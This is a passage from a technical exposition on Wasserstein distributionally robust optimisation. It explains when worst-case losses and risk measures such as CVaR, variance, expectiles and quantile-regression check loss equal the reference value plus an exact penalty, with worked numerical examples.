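| Median regression | \|t\| | every order | additive |
| Support vector machine | max(0, 1 − t) | above 1 | neither |
| Support vector regression, h > 0 | max(0, \|t\| − h) | above 1 | neither |
| Logistic regression | log(1 + e^(−t)) | above 1 | neither |
| Huber regression | quadratic, then linear | above 1 | neither |

The first row contains the square-root lasso. A lower partial moment is the average p-th power of the amount by which a loss exceeds a target c, and finance has used such measures since the 1970s.

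The root form also fails for the losses in the last four rows. Their slopes are bounded, so the worst-case average loss grows at most in proportion to r, whereas the root form would make it grow like rᵖ.

When m = 0, the square of the fourth function on the list is t² + 2h|t| + h². Training on a mixture of squared and absolute errors therefore also has the root form, as long as the constant h² stays inside the root.

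### Why the list for the root form is complete

Theorem 7 is the converse. If p is an integer greater than 1, no other nonnegative, convex, Lipschitz function ℓ has the root form for every reference distribution and every radius.

References with all their mass at a single output t again show why. Suppose ℓ(t) is positive and the root form holds with constant C. As before, moving all the mass together shows that ℓ never rises faster than C. The worst case must bring the L^p norm of the loss arbitrarily close to ℓ(t) + Cr, so Minkowski's inequality must be nearly an equality, which makes the increase in loss nearly proportional to the starting loss. Because the starting loss is the same for all the mass, almost all of it must gain about Cr, and so must move by about r. This is impossible if the slope of ℓ at t is strictly between −C and C.

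So ℓ has slope C or −C wherever it is positive. A convex function with this property is one of the two hinges if it is zero on a half-line, and the insensitive loss if it is zero on a bounded interval or at a single point. If it is positive everywhere, it has a single kink and is the absolute value plus a constant.

The argument does not require p to be an integer, and Huang and colleagues removed that restriction. They proved that, for every real p above 1, a nonnegative convex loss of the whole data point has the root form exactly when it is the positive part of a maximum of linear functions whose weight vectors all have the same dual norm. When the loss depends only on a scalar output, the only possible slopes are c and −c, so the maximum is a line or c|t − m| + b. Taking the positive part gives the four functions of Wu and colleagues.

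Adding a constant to a loss can take it off the list, even though the loss still has a simple exact formula. Suppose the loss is t² + 16, the data have a mean square output of 9, and the order-2 ball has radius 1. The worst-case mean loss is (3 + 1)² + 16 = 32, and its root is 5.66. The root form would give √(9 + 16) + 1 = 6, so it fails, and √(t² + 16) is not on the list. But subtracting 16 recovers the exact formula for squared loss, and the constant has no effect on which weights are best.

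### Exponential loss

The exponential loss e^(−t) used in AdaBoost grows faster than any power of |t| as t decreases, so its worst-case expectation is infinite at every finite order, just as the worst-case expectation of squared loss is infinite at order 1. If all the data have output t = 0, an order-2 ball of radius 0.5 allows 0.0625% of the mass to move to t = −20. The loss there is about 485 million, which adds about 300,000 to the average.

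Over a ball of order infinity, the worst case multiplies the average loss by e^r. Taking logarithms turns this factor into a sum:

log(worst-case E[e^(−βᵀZ)]) = log(E[e^(−βᵀZ)] under F₀) + ε‖β‖∗.

If the average loss is 0.4 and r is 0.5, the worst-case average is 0.66, and the logarithm rises from −0.92 to −0.42. This increase is r times a constant that equals 1 for every data set, radius and weight vector, so the logarithm of the average loss has an exact additive penalty, although the average does not. Since the logarithm is an increasing function, minimising the worst-case average or its logarithm gives the same weights.

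The logarithm of the average exponential is a risk measure, known in finance as the entropic risk measure. It is monotone, and adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk. These two properties are enough for an exact penalty of r over an order-infinity ball, because the worst case for a monotone measure raises every loss by r. The entropic measure is not coherent, since doubling every loss does not in general double the risk.

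### Losses with several linear pieces

The additive form also holds for some models whose output is not linear in the data. Here f(z) is again the loss of a fixed model at the data point z, and L is the Lipschitz constant of f. Huang and colleagues proved that, for orders above 1, the worst-case mean of f equals the ordinary mean plus Lε for every reference distribution and radius ε if and only if, from every data point and for every distance d, some move of length d raises f by Ld.

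The convex functions that meet this condition are the maxima of linear functions whose weight vectors all have the same dual norm. One example is the absolute loss |βᵀz|, which is the maximum of βᵀz and −βᵀz. Another is max(z₁, z₂), the larger of two losses, because raising the larger coordinate by d raises the maximum by d.

Above order 1, the exact penalty fails when the gradients of the loss's linear pieces have different norms. With f(z) = max(z₁, 3z₂), Euclidean distance, order 2 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case mean rises by 0.1 if all the data are at (5, 0) and by 0.3 if they are all at (0, 5). Over an order-1 ball it rises by 0.3 in both cases, because a tiny mass can move from (5, 0) far enough along z₂ to reach the steeper piece. Huang and colleagues proved that at order 1 every convex f with Lipschitz constant L has the exact penalty Lε. When training chooses the pieces, their norms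 will usually differ, so above order 1 the exact penalty mostly holds only for models that fix the norms in advance.

The projection identity, in which the outputs f(Z) range over a full one-dimensional Wasserstein ball, is a stronger property. It requires that f can also fall by Ld from every point. With Euclidean distance, only linear functions qualify. If distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, other functions also qualify, such as z₁ + sin z₂, which an adversary can raise or lower at the full rate by moving z₁ alone.

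### Exact formulas outside the theorems

The theorems of Wu and colleagues rule out one constant that works for every reference distribution and every radius, in one of two specific forms. They do not exclude several useful results.

An exact penalty may hold for a particular data set. If every training output is at or above zero, the plain hinge is linear as the outputs rise, and its worst-case mean increases by exactly r at every order and radius. If half of the outputs are at −1 and half at 1, the order-2 increase is exactly 0.707r for every radius up to 1.41. The sufficient conditions of Chu and colleagues can apply to a particular data set, since the constant in their formula can depend on the training points. This matters, for example, over an order-2 ball with the loss max(t², 1), which ignores errors smaller than 1. Its square root, max(|t|, 1), is flat at a positive height near zero,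 so it is not among the four. The root form still holds exactly if every output is at least 1 in absolute value. But if all the outputs are at 0 and r = 0.5, the worst-case root is √1.25 ≈ 1.12, while the root form would give 1.5.

This may be the more relevant standard for someone training one model on one data set, but they still have to check the condition at every weight vector that training might visit, because changing the weights changes the outputs. For example, a support vector machine can have all its training points on the steep side of the hinge at one weight vector and almost none at another.

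Wu and colleagues remark that a loss not on their lists would need some other form of regularisation. The gradient penalty of Gao and colleagues is one candidate, though it is only approximate for most losses. Another option is to change the transport cost, which in the Wasserstein distance is a power of a norm. *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) relates robust problems to several kinds of variation and Lipschitz penalties for transport costs that are not a power of any distance.

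The theorems compare the two objectives with every weight held fixed, so the optimal values can still be equal, as Zhang and colleagues proved for quantile regression with a free intercept.

The *Management Science* version also extends the exact results to a larger ball. Wu and colleagues show that, for linear decision rules and any objective, the Wasserstein problem coincides with one that uses the max-sliced Wasserstein distance. This distance is the largest Wasserstein distance between the projections of two distributions onto a line, taken over all directions of dual norm 1.

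Projection never increases the Wasserstein distance, so the max-sliced ball contains the Wasserstein ball of the same radius, and in many dimensions it is much larger. For a linear model, the extra distributions do not change the worst-case risk. By definition, the output of any distribution in the max-sliced ball lies within r = ε‖β‖∗ of the reference output, and the projection identity shows that the ordinary ball already produces every such output. Each exact penalty for a linear model is therefore also exact for the max-sliced ball.

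## Variance, higher-moment and other coherent risk measures, from 2022

The losses on Wu and colleagues' lists are fixed functions of the output. Variance and CVaR instead compare each output with a threshold that depends on the data, which is the mean for variance and a quantile for CVaR. The 2022 preprint proves that many measures of this kind also have an exact penalty, which follows from the root form for fixed losses. Some coherent risk measures have no exact penalty, and these can be identified from their spectral weights.

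### Minimising over a threshold

Write X for the model's output and X₀ for the output under the reference distribution. CVaR at level α is the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of t + E[max(X − t, 0)]/(1 − α). Variance is the smallest value of E[(X − t)²], and the best t is the mean. Wu and colleagues study two general forms that include these examples:

ρ(X) = minimum over t of t + (E[ℓ(X − t)ᵖ])^(1/p),

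V(X) = minimum over t of E[ℓ(X − t)ᵖ].

To find the worst case of ρ over a ball of order p, one has to maximise over distributions a quantity that is itself a minimum over t. For a fixed t the answer is already known. If ℓ is c times one of the four losses with a root form, the worst case adds exactly cr to the root, where r = ε‖β‖∗. If the maximum and the minimum can trade places, then

worst-case ρ = minimum over t of [t + (E[ℓ(X₀ − t)ᵖ])^(1/p) + cr] = ρ(X₀) + cr.

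The term cr does not depend on t, so the best threshold is the same as without the ball.

Half of the exchange is always valid. Choosing t after seeing the distribution can only lower the result, so the right-hand side is at least an upper bound. This is the bound that the theorem of Chu and colleagues gives for CVaR at order 1. Equality needs a minimax theorem, and Wu and colleagues use one that Maurice Sion proved in 1958. They check its conditions as follows:

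- For a fixed t, the objective is concave in the distribution, because an expectation is linear in the distribution and the p-th root is a concave function.
- For a fixed distribution, the objective is convex in t, by Minkowski's inequality.
- Only a bounded range of t matters. Moving the distribution within the ball changes the objective by at most a fixed amount, which is the same at every t. The objective at the reference grows without limit as t goes to plus or minus infinity, so the best thresholds for all distributions in the ball lie in one interval.

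The last condition requires c to be greater than 1. With the hinge and c = 1, the objective tends to the mean of X as t goes to minus infinity, and the measure equals the mean.

### Higher-moment risk measures

In 2007 Pavlo Krokhmal proposed a family of coherent measures that replace the average excess over the threshold in CVaR with its L^p norm:

ρ(X) = minimum over t of t + c (E[max(X − t, 0)ᵖ])^(1/p).

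With p = 1 and c = 1/(1 − α), this is CVaR. With p = 2, large excesses count more than in CVaR because the formula squares them. Over a ball of the same order p, the threshold exchange gives

worst-case value = ρ(βᵀZ) under F₀ + c ε‖β‖∗.

For the ten losses of the earlier sections (−2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6, 10) with p = 2 and c = 2, the best threshold is 1.23 and the measure equals 7.66. With an output ball of radius 0.5, the worst-case value is 8.66. The worst-case distribution increases each loss that exceeds the threshold, in proportion to the excess, so 10 becomes 11.36, 6 becomes 6.74, 3 becomes 3.28 and 2 becomes 2.12. CVaR at level 0.75 also has constant 2 at order 2, but its value on the ten losses is 7, because it weights all losses in the worst quarter equally.

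The two constants agree because the higher-moment measure is the largest weighted average of the losses over all nonnegative weights that average 1 and have an L^q norm of at most c. The weights for CVaR at level 0.75 have a norm of exactly c, but other weights with the same norm give a larger average for these ten losses.

### Variance and deviation measures

The second general form, V, covers variance. At order 2 with ℓ(x) = |x|, the exchange gives

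worst-case variance = (standard deviation of βᵀZ under F₀ + ε‖β‖∗)².

Blanchet, Chen and Zhou (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with Wasserstein Distances*, had already proved this by a different argument. On the ten losses, the variance is 11.6 and the standard deviation 3.41. Over an output ball of radius 0.5, the worst-case standard deviation is 3.91 and the worst-case variance 15.3. The worst case leaves the mean at 2 and increases each loss's distance from it by 14.7%. The standard deviation therefore rises by exactly the radius, which is the additive penalty that Wozabal had already found.

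The first general form also recovers Wozabal's constant for the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation σ. At order 2 with ℓ(x) = c|x|, the best threshold lies σ/√(c² − 1) below the mean, and the measure works out as

mean + √(c² − 1) × σ.

If κ is the multiple of σ, then c = √(1 + κ²), which is the constant in Wozabal's formula.

Investors also use CVaR as a measure of spread, by applying it to the loss minus its mean. This CVaR-deviation is CVaR minus the mean, so its weights are the CVaR weights minus 1: α/(1 − α) on the worst 1 − α of the mass and −1 on the rest. Wu and colleagues prove that its penalty constant is the L^q norm of these weights. At level 0.8:

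| Order of the ball | CVaR | CVaR-deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1.6 |

On the ten losses, the CVaR-deviation is 8 − 2 = 6. Over an order-2 output ball of radius 0.5, the worst case raises the two largest losses by 1 and lowers the other eight by 0.25. The mean stays at 2, CVaR rises to 9 and the deviation rises to 7. At order infinity, both raising the large losses and lowering the small ones increase the deviation, so the constant is above 1. The proof covers any distortion measure applied to the loss minus its mean, provided its weights never decrease towards the worst losses.

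### Support vector machines with a movable threshold

The ν-support vector machine minimises CVaR at level 1 − ν, the average of the worst fraction ν of the losses, so its penalty constant is ν^(−1/p) at every order p. Its threshold moves with the data to keep a fraction ν of the mass on the steep side of the hinge. In the ordinary support vector machine that share varies with the data, so there is no exact penalty above order 1.

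Support vector regression shows the same contrast. With a fixed insensitive zone, it has no exact penalty for Wasserstein orders above 1. ν-support vector regression minimises the CVaR of the absolute error, and Wu and colleagues prove that this has the same exact penalty as CVaR itself. They extend the result to any spectral risk measure of the absolute error.

For the ν-support vector machine, the penalty often leaves the classifier unchanged. CVaR doubles when the weights double, so the problem needs a limit on their size, for example ‖β‖∗ ≤ 1. Suppose ν is 0.1 and, for the best weights of norm 1, the worst tenth of the training points has an average output of 0.4. The CVaR of the negated output is then −0.4. Over an order-1 ball of radius ε, the constant is 10, so the worst-case value is −0.4 + 10ε. Scaling the weights down by a factor s multiplies both terms by s. For any radius below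 0.04, the best classifier is therefore the same as with no ball. Above 0.04, the best choice is β = 0, which classifies nothing. The exact penalty gives the radius up to which the fitted classifier has a guarantee. If the size limit uses a different norm from the penalty, the penalty can change the classifier.

Kuhn and colleagues cover spectral risk measures of a loss, such as the CVaR of the logistic loss. At order 1, if the spectral weights are bounded, the loss is convex with Lipschitz constant L and the data can move anywhere, the worst-case risk has a closed form. Its penalty constant is L times the largest spectral weight, which is 10 for the logistic loss and CVaR at level 0.9.

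An exact penalty also helps with statistical guarantees. Wu and colleagues' guarantee for a single weight vector holds for any measure, but a guarantee for a trained model has to cover every weight vector that training could produce. They therefore require ρ to change by at most a constant times the L^k distance between two outputs, for some k up to p. A measure with an exact penalty C meets this requirement with k = p and constant C, because the second output lies in a ball around the first. The radius then has to shrink like √(log N / N), slightly more slowly than 1/√N, and the bound gains an extra term of order 1/N.

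### A test for coherent measures

Spectral measures are only some of the coherent ones. Shigeo Kusuoka proved in 2001 that, under mild conditions, a coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the loss is the largest value in a family of spectral measures:

ρ(G) = supremum over ψ in Ψ of ∫₀¹ G⁻¹(u) ψ(u) du.

Each ψ is a nonnegative, nondecreasing weight function that integrates to 1. Write ρ_ψ for the spectral measure with weights ψ. The worst case over a ball of radius r around G₀ is then a supremum over both distributions and weights. Two suprema can always trade places, so no minimax theorem is necessary, and the formula for a single spectral measure gives

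worst-case value = supremum over ψ in Ψ of [ρ_ψ(G₀) + r‖ψ‖_q].

For this to equal ρ(G₀) + Cr at every reference and every radius, two things must hold:

1. No ψ in Ψ has an L^q norm above C. Otherwise, at a large enough radius, the term for that ψ alone would exceed ρ(G₀) + Cr.
2. At every reference, some weights come arbitrarily close to attaining ρ(G₀) while their norms come arbitrarily close to C. Given the first condition, neither part of the bracket can exceed its limit, so their sum reaches ρ(G₀) + Cr only if both parts reach their limits together.

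The two conditions are also sufficient, so a coherent measure has an exact penalty if and only if, for any data, the weights that determine its value can have the largest norm in the family.

Wozabal's condition is stricter than the test because it requires every subgradient to have norm C, so whether CVaR satisfies it depends on the family chosen. The test requires only that some of the maximising weights have that norm, and its result does not depend on the family because the worst-case value does not.

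Higher-moment measures meet the condition when the order of the ball matches their exponent. This is because their family contains all weights with L^q norm up to c, and some weights with norm exactly c always attain the maximum. They fail at other finite orders. For example, with exponent 2 and c = 2, the worst case over an order-1 ball is infinite because the family contains arbitrarily large weights. Over an order-4 ball and for small r, the worst-case value rises by 1.41 per unit of r if a quarter of the losses are 1 and the rest 0, but by 1.30 if only a tenth are 1.

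Published characterisations cover neighbouring classes. Huang and colleagues settled the case of expected losses. For an expected convex loss minimised over a threshold, Zhang and colleagues proved that, at orders above 1, only the loss used in quantile regression has an exact penalty. For coherent measures, the nearest general statement seems to be a theorem by Righi (2024), in *A note on robust convex risk measures*, which gives the worst-case value at every radius as

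ρ(X₀) + ε × the largest L^q norm among the subgradients at X₀,

for a one-dimensional loss. The test shows why this is always a lower bound, since any weights that attain ρ(X₀) are available to the adversary. It is not an equality in general, as the next example shows.

### Semideviation and expectiles

Upper semideviation is the average amount by which losses exceed their mean, counting smaller losses as zero. The mean plus the semideviation,

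ρ(X) = E[X] + E[max(X − E[X], 0)],

is a coherent measure. Suppose that a share π of the losses lies above the mean and none lies exactly at it. The weights are then 2 − π on the losses above the mean and 1 − π on those below. Their mean square is 1 + π(1 − π), so at order 2 and small radii the worst-case value rises at the rate

√(1 + π(1 − π)).

The rate is 1.118 if half of the losses are above the mean and 1.044 if a tenth are, so no single constant works. Only weights that split the mass in half have the largest norm in the family, 1.118.

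The semideviation is half the average distance from the mean. Measuring distance from the median instead restores the exact penalty. The mean plus half the average distance from the median is one of Wozabal's measures, and its constant at order 2 is √1.25 ≈ 1.118 for every data set because the median splits the mass in half.

In the first case below, half the losses are 1 and half are 0. In the second, a tenth are 1 and the rest are 0. The figures are the rates at which the worst-case value rises with r when r is small and the order is 2.

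| Measure | Half are 1 | A tenth are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level 0.8 | 2.236 | 2.236 |
| Higher-moment measure, exponent 2, c = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean + half the average distance from the median | 1.118 | 1.118 |
| Mean + semideviation | 1.118 | 1.044 |
| Expectile at level 0.8 | 1.166 | 1.216 |

The expectile at level τ is the number e at which τ times the average excess above e equals (1 − τ) times the average shortfall below it. It is coherent when τ is at least 0.5. At level 0.8, losses above e get four times the weight of losses below it. The normalised weights depend on how many losses lie on each side of e, so expectiles fail the test for the same reason as the semideviation.

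The second set of losses also shows where Righi's formula fails. The mean plus semideviation is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, and the formula gives a worst case of 0.19 + 1.044r. This is correct up to a radius of about 0.26. Beyond that, the adversary does better with weights that give a slightly lower average of the original losses but have a larger norm. At r = 1, the formula gives 1.234, but the true worst case is 1.274. Righi's proof assumes that no weights in the family have a smaller norm than those that determine the worst case, and the semideviation violates this assumption.

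Zhou and Liu (2024), in *On Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Mean Semi-Absolute Deviation Portfolio Model*, study a related problem, in which an investor minimises the average shortfall of the portfolio return below its own mean. They use an order-1 ball and a portfolio without short positions, and measure distance by the largest change in any asset's return. Their formula for the worst case is

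average of max(mean return − return − ε, 0) + ε.

Here the radius appears inside the hinge as well as outside it, so the formula is not a plain penalty. It also understates the worst case when most returns lie below the mean. Suppose nine of ten returns are 0, one is 1, and ε is 0.05. The mean is 0.1 and the average shortfall is 0.09. The formula gives a worst case of 0.095. But moving the largest return from 1 to 1.5 uses exactly the allowed average distance and raises the mean to 0.15, so the average shortfall becomes 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. For small radii, the correct increase in the average shortfall is ε times the share of returns above the mean or the share below it, whichever is larger. That is 0.9ε in this example and 0.5ε when the returns split evenly, so the semideviation has no exact penalty at order 1 either.

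One can still compute the worst case of a measure that fails the test, for instance from the supremum over ψ. *First-order Conditions for Optimization in the Wasserstein Space* (2022) instead derives optimality conditions for functions of a whole distribution and uses them to study the worst case, over order-2 balls, of risks other than expected values.

### Balls of order infinity and the entropic measure

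At order infinity, every coherent measure passes the test with constant 1, because nonnegative weights that average 1 have an L¹ norm of 1. Its penalty is therefore ε‖β‖∗. Wu and colleagues show that the same penalty applies to every measure that is monotone and rises by c when the constant c is added to the loss. Their result covers the entropic measure, which is not coherent, and VaR, which is not convex.

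Both conditions matter. Neither the CVaR-deviation nor the standard deviation is monotone. At order infinity, the CVaR-deviation's constant is 2α instead of 1, and the standard deviation has no exact penalty. For small radii, the standard deviation's rate is the average distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.76 for the ten losses and 1 for losses that are 1 or −1 with equal probability.

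A risk measure can also be monotone without shifting with constants. Centrone, Hitaj and colleagues (2026), in *Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications*, develop robust versions of such measures, which suit markets where a sure amount of cash does not reduce risk one for one, possibly because the interest rate is uncertain. Suppose a firm values next year's average loss at the least favourable discount factor between 0.9 and 1. The worst case over a Wasserstein ball of radius r adds r to this value when the average is a loss of 10, but only 0.9r when it is a gain of 10 and r is below 10. For law-invariant measures of this general kind, the paper gives an estimate of the worst case over a Wasserstein ball but no identity.

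The worst case of the entropic measure, (1/γ) log E[e^(γX)], is infinite at every finite order, as it is for the exponential loss. Righi nevertheless lists the measure as an example of the theorem. With γ = 1, all the reference mass at 0 and an order-2 ball of radius 0.5, the theorem's formula gives a worst case of 0.5, but moving 0.01% of the mass to 50 stays within the ball and already raises the measure to about 40.8. The entropic measure violates the theorem's assumption that the risk measure is finite for every loss with a finite p-th moment.

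### Mean plus variance

Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean gives a measure with an exact penalty at order 2, but adding a multiple of the variance does not. Jiang, Zhang and Zou (2026), in *Extremal Mean-Variance Functionals over Wasserstein Balls*, published in September 2026, solved the second problem by looking at which pairs of mean and standard deviation occur in the ball. Write μ₀ and σ₀ for the mean and standard deviation of the reference. The squared order-2 distance between two distributions on the line is

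(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + a term for the difference in shape,

and the last term is zero if one distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the other. The attainable pairs (μ, σ) therefore fill the disc of radius r around (μ₀, σ₀), apart from any part of it where σ would be negative. For an objective that depends only on μ and σ, the worst case is a point on the edge of this disc.

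The objective μ + κσ is linear, so its maximum over the disc is μ₀ + κσ₀ + r√(1 + κ²). The objective μ + γσ² is curved. Its maximum lies in the direction with angle θ from the μ axis, where θ solves

tan θ = 2γ(σ₀ + r sin θ),

and the increase depends on σ₀ and grows faster than r. Jiang and colleagues also write the worst-case value as the minimum over λ > γ of

μ₀ + λγσ₀²/(λ − γ) + 1/(4λ) + λr².

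For mean 0, variance 1, γ = 1 and r = 0.1, the best λ is almost exactly 12. The worst-case value is 12/11 + 1/48 + 0.12 ≈ 1.232. The worst-case distribution is the reference shifted up by 0.042 and stretched by 9.1%.

One might instead add the two separate worst cases: the mean can rise by 0.1, and the variance can rise to 1.1² = 1.21, for a total of 1.31. No single distribution in the ball does both, since each uses the whole radius. The sum is a valid upper bound, but a loose one:

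| Reference standard deviation | r | Reference value | Joint worst case | Separate worst cases, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.232 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.480 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.422 | 4.51 |

The worst cases of the mean and the variance can be taken separately when the mean appears in a constraint. In Blanchet, Chen and Zhou's portfolio problem, the investor minimises the worst-case variance, and the average return must meet a target under every distribution in the ball. This is equivalent to minimising the standard deviation plus ε‖β‖∗ over portfolios whose average return in the data is at least the target plus ε‖β‖∗. *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (October 2026) instead treats the weighted sum of mean and variance as a single objective. That problem reduces to minimising the worst-case variance when the mean has no weight.

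The joint problem is still equivalent to a penalised one in the weaker sense of equal fitted models. Suppose the weights β̂ minimise the worst-case value of mean + γ × variance over a convex set, and let σ̂ be the standard deviation of the output in that worst case. Differentiating the worst-case value shows that β̂ also minimises

mean + κσ₀(β) + √(1 + κ²) ε‖β‖∗, with κ = 2γσ̂,

where σ₀(β) is the standard deviation of the output under the reference. This is the exact penalised form of the mean plus κ standard deviations. In the example with variance 1 and r = 0.1, σ̂ is 1.09, so κ is 2.18 and the penalty coefficient is 2.40. As with the standard lasso, the user knows the coefficient only after solving the robust problem.

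## Quantile regression, where the robust and penalised models differ in their intercept, 2026

Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, predicts a chosen quantile of the response, such as the level that demand stays below 90% of the time. Risk managers use it to estimate VaR, and economists use it to study unusually low growth. Zhang and colleagues proved in March 2026 that, for a Wasserstein ball of any order, its worst-case expected loss exactly equals the expected loss under the distribution at the ball's centre plus a penalty. Above order 1, this generally holds only after optimising the intercept, the constant term of the model.

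Quantile regression estimates the α-quantile by minimising the average check loss. For a prediction error t, this loss is αt if t is positive and (1 − α)|t| if t is negative. At α = 0.9, predicting one unit too low adds nine times as much loss as predicting one unit too high. Raising a prediction slightly reduces the loss by α per unit for each data point above it and increases the loss by 1 − α per unit for each point below it. These effects balance when a share α of the points lies below the prediction.

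The newsvendor problem, a standard model of how much stock to order, has the same structure. If a shop loses 0.9 for each unit of demand it cannot meet and 0.1 for each unsold unit, its cost is a check loss at level 0.9, and its best order is the 0.9-quantile of demand.

### Fixed and free intercepts

Suppose the model predicts s + bᵀx, where s is the intercept. With β = (1, −b), the output βᵀZ is still y − bᵀx, so the prediction error is βᵀZ − s. The output ball has radius r = ε‖β‖∗.

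For the Wasserstein distance of order 1, the theorem for Lipschitz losses gives an exact penalty of max(α, 1 − α) r at every intercept. For higher orders, the classification of losses at a fixed threshold rules out an exact penalty for the check loss, except at the median (α = 1/2).

To see how it fails, suppose the shop sold exactly 100 units every day. The model has no features, so ‖β‖∗ is 1. With α = 0.9 and an order-2 ball of radius 10, the penalised objective is the ordinary average cost plus a penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3.

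| Units ordered | Worst-case cost | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.00 | 3.00 |
| 105 | 4.56 | 3.50 |
| 110 | 3.13 | 4.00 |
| 113.3 | 3.00 | 4.33 |
| 120 | 3.25 | 5.00 |

Both columns have a minimum of 3, but at different order quantities. If the shop orders 100 units, the adversary can raise demand to 110 every day, which costs 0.9 × 10 = 9, three times the penalised objective. If it orders 120, the penalised objective is higher than the worst-case cost.

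The theorem of Zhang and colleagues states that, for every slope vector b,

min over s of worst-case E[ℓ(βᵀZ − s)] = min over s of E[ℓ(βᵀZ − s)] under F₀ + c ε‖β‖∗,

where ℓ is the check loss and

c = (α^q (1 − α) + α(1 − α)^q)^(1/q).

At order 1, c is max(α, 1 − α), and at order infinity it is 2α(1 − α). Since the identity holds for every b, the robust and penalised problems have the same best slopes as well as the same optimal value. If s̄ is the best intercept in the penalised problem, the best robust intercept at orders above 1 is

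s̄ + (1/q)(α^q − (1 − α)^q) c^(1−q) ε‖β‖∗.

At order 1 it is s̄ itself.

### How the intercept absorbs the shift

The proof uses the price on movement from the earlier duality argument. At order 2, let λ be the price per unit of squared distance and t the prediction error at a data point. The worst-case value at a given intercept is

minimum over λ of λr² + E[maximum over y of ℓ(y) − λ(y − t)²].

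The check loss is the larger of two straight lines, αy and −(1 − α)y, so one can solve the inner problem for each line separately. For the first line, the best move is up by α/(2λ), which gives αt + α²/(4λ). For the second, it is down by (1 − α)/(2λ), which gives −(1 − α)t + (1 − α)²/(4λ). The larger of these two results is again a check loss, moved sideways and raised:

ℓ(t + (2α − 1)/(4λ)) + α(1 − α)/(4λ).

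Since t is βᵀZ − s, raising s by (2α − 1)/(4λ) cancels the sideways shift exactly. The smallest average check loss over all intercepts is therefore the same for every λ, and the only terms that still depend on λ are

λr² + α(1 − α)/(4λ).

The terms in λ have minimum √(α(1 − α)) r, at λ = √(α(1 − α))/(2r). At α = 0.9 the penalty is 0.3r and the intercept shift is 0.8r/0.6 ≈ 1.33r. With r = 10, the shift raises an order of 100 units to 113.3.

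If the intercept is fixed, the shift stays inside the loss, so the best λ and the increase in the worst-case value both depend on where the data lie relative to the intercept. At the median, 2α − 1 is zero and there is no shift, so the absolute loss has an exact penalty even at a fixed intercept.

Zhang and colleagues also found a worst-case distribution for the optimal robust model. At α = 0.9 and Wasserstein order 2, it raises the top tenth of the outputs by 3r and lowers the rest by r/3. For the shop, demand is then 130 on a tenth of days and 96.7 on the others. Any order between 96.7 and 130 is optimal for this distribution and has an expected cost of 3, so ordering 100 is as good as ordering 113.3. But only an order of 113.3 keeps the expected cost at or below 3 for every distribution in the ball.

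This affects what a penalised fit can guarantee. Zhang and colleagues bound the test loss of the penalised model by the penalised objective plus max(α, 1 − α) c r. At α = 0.9 and order 2, the extra term is 0.27r. For the shop, the bound is 3 + 2.7 = 5.7, but the worst-case cost of ordering 100 units is 9, so the worst-case argument doesn't support a term that small. An extra term of (max(α, 1 − α) − c) r, here 0.6r, is always enough, because the order-1 penalty is an upper bound for every higher order. For the shop, it gives a bound of exactly 9.

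### The role of the order

The table gives the penalty and the increase in the intercept at α = 0.9, both as multiples of ε‖β‖∗.

| Order | Penalty coefficient c | Intercept correction | Correction divided by c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 1.38 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 4.44 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 4.75 |
| ∞ | 0.18 | 0.8 | 4.44 |

The last column matters to users who tune the penalty strength, c times ε. At a given strength, the order affects only the intercept, not the slopes. Orders 2 and infinity give the same intercept at any α, so tuning over all radii produces the same set of models for both.

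For quantiles below the median the correction is negative, since predictions that are too high then cost more.

An order-1 ball leaves the intercept at the ordinary quantile of the residuals, whatever the radius. Zhang and colleagues point out that this happens in an earlier robust model by Qi, Cao and Shen (2022), which first fits the slopes by least squares and then takes an order-1 ball around the distribution of the residuals. The robust formulation therefore doesn't change the quantile in that model. In the shop example, too, an order-1 ball of any size would leave the order at 100.

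### The same coefficient from CVaR

The check loss can also be written as max(t, 0) − (1 − α)t. Averaging this over the prediction error X − s, where X is the output, gives

E[ℓ(X − s)] = (1 − α) × (s + E[max(X − s, 0)]/(1 − α) − E[X]).

Minimising the first two terms in the bracket over s gives CVaR, so the minimised check loss is (1 − α)(CVaR − mean). *Biased Mean Quadrangle and Applications* (2026) includes this pairing of check loss and CVaR in the "quantile quadrangle", a scheme by Rockafellar and Uryasev that links measures of risk, deviation and error.

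CVaR minus the mean is the CVaR-deviation, whose penalty constant Wu and colleagues derived in 2022. Multiplying that constant by 1 − α gives c. For example, at level 0.8 and order 2 the constant is 2, so c is 0.4. The ten losses of the earlier sections have a CVaR-deviation of 6, so the minimised check loss is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Over an output ball of radius 0.5, the worst-case CVaR-deviation is 7, and the minimised check loss rises to 0.2 × 7 = 1.4.

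The results of Wu and colleagues on the CVaR-deviation and the variance are identities for objectives that are minimised over a location, although Zhang and colleagues write that no comparable identities seem to exist. The 2022 result gives the worst case of a quantity in which s adjusts to each distribution, whereas someone fitting a model has to choose s before knowing the distribution. The two problems have the same optimal value by a minimax theorem, but only the second determines a robust intercept.

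### Check losses are the only convex losses with this property

Zhang and colleagues also proved a converse. Let ℓ be any convex loss, and let ρ(X) be the smallest value of E[ℓ(X − s)] over all s. For orders above 1, if the worst-case value of ρ equals the reference value plus a constant times the radius for every reference distribution and radius, then ℓ is a check loss up to scaling, shifting and an added constant.

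With a fixed threshold, only straight-line and absolute-value losses have an additive penalty. Minimising over the threshold excludes straight lines, because their minimum would be minus infinity, and adds all losses with unequal slopes on the two sides.

The main part of the proof starts with a reference distribution that has all its mass at 0 and a loss shifted and scaled so that its minimum is ℓ(0) = 0 and the penalty constant is 1. Let X be a worst-case output at radius r, so ρ(X) = r.

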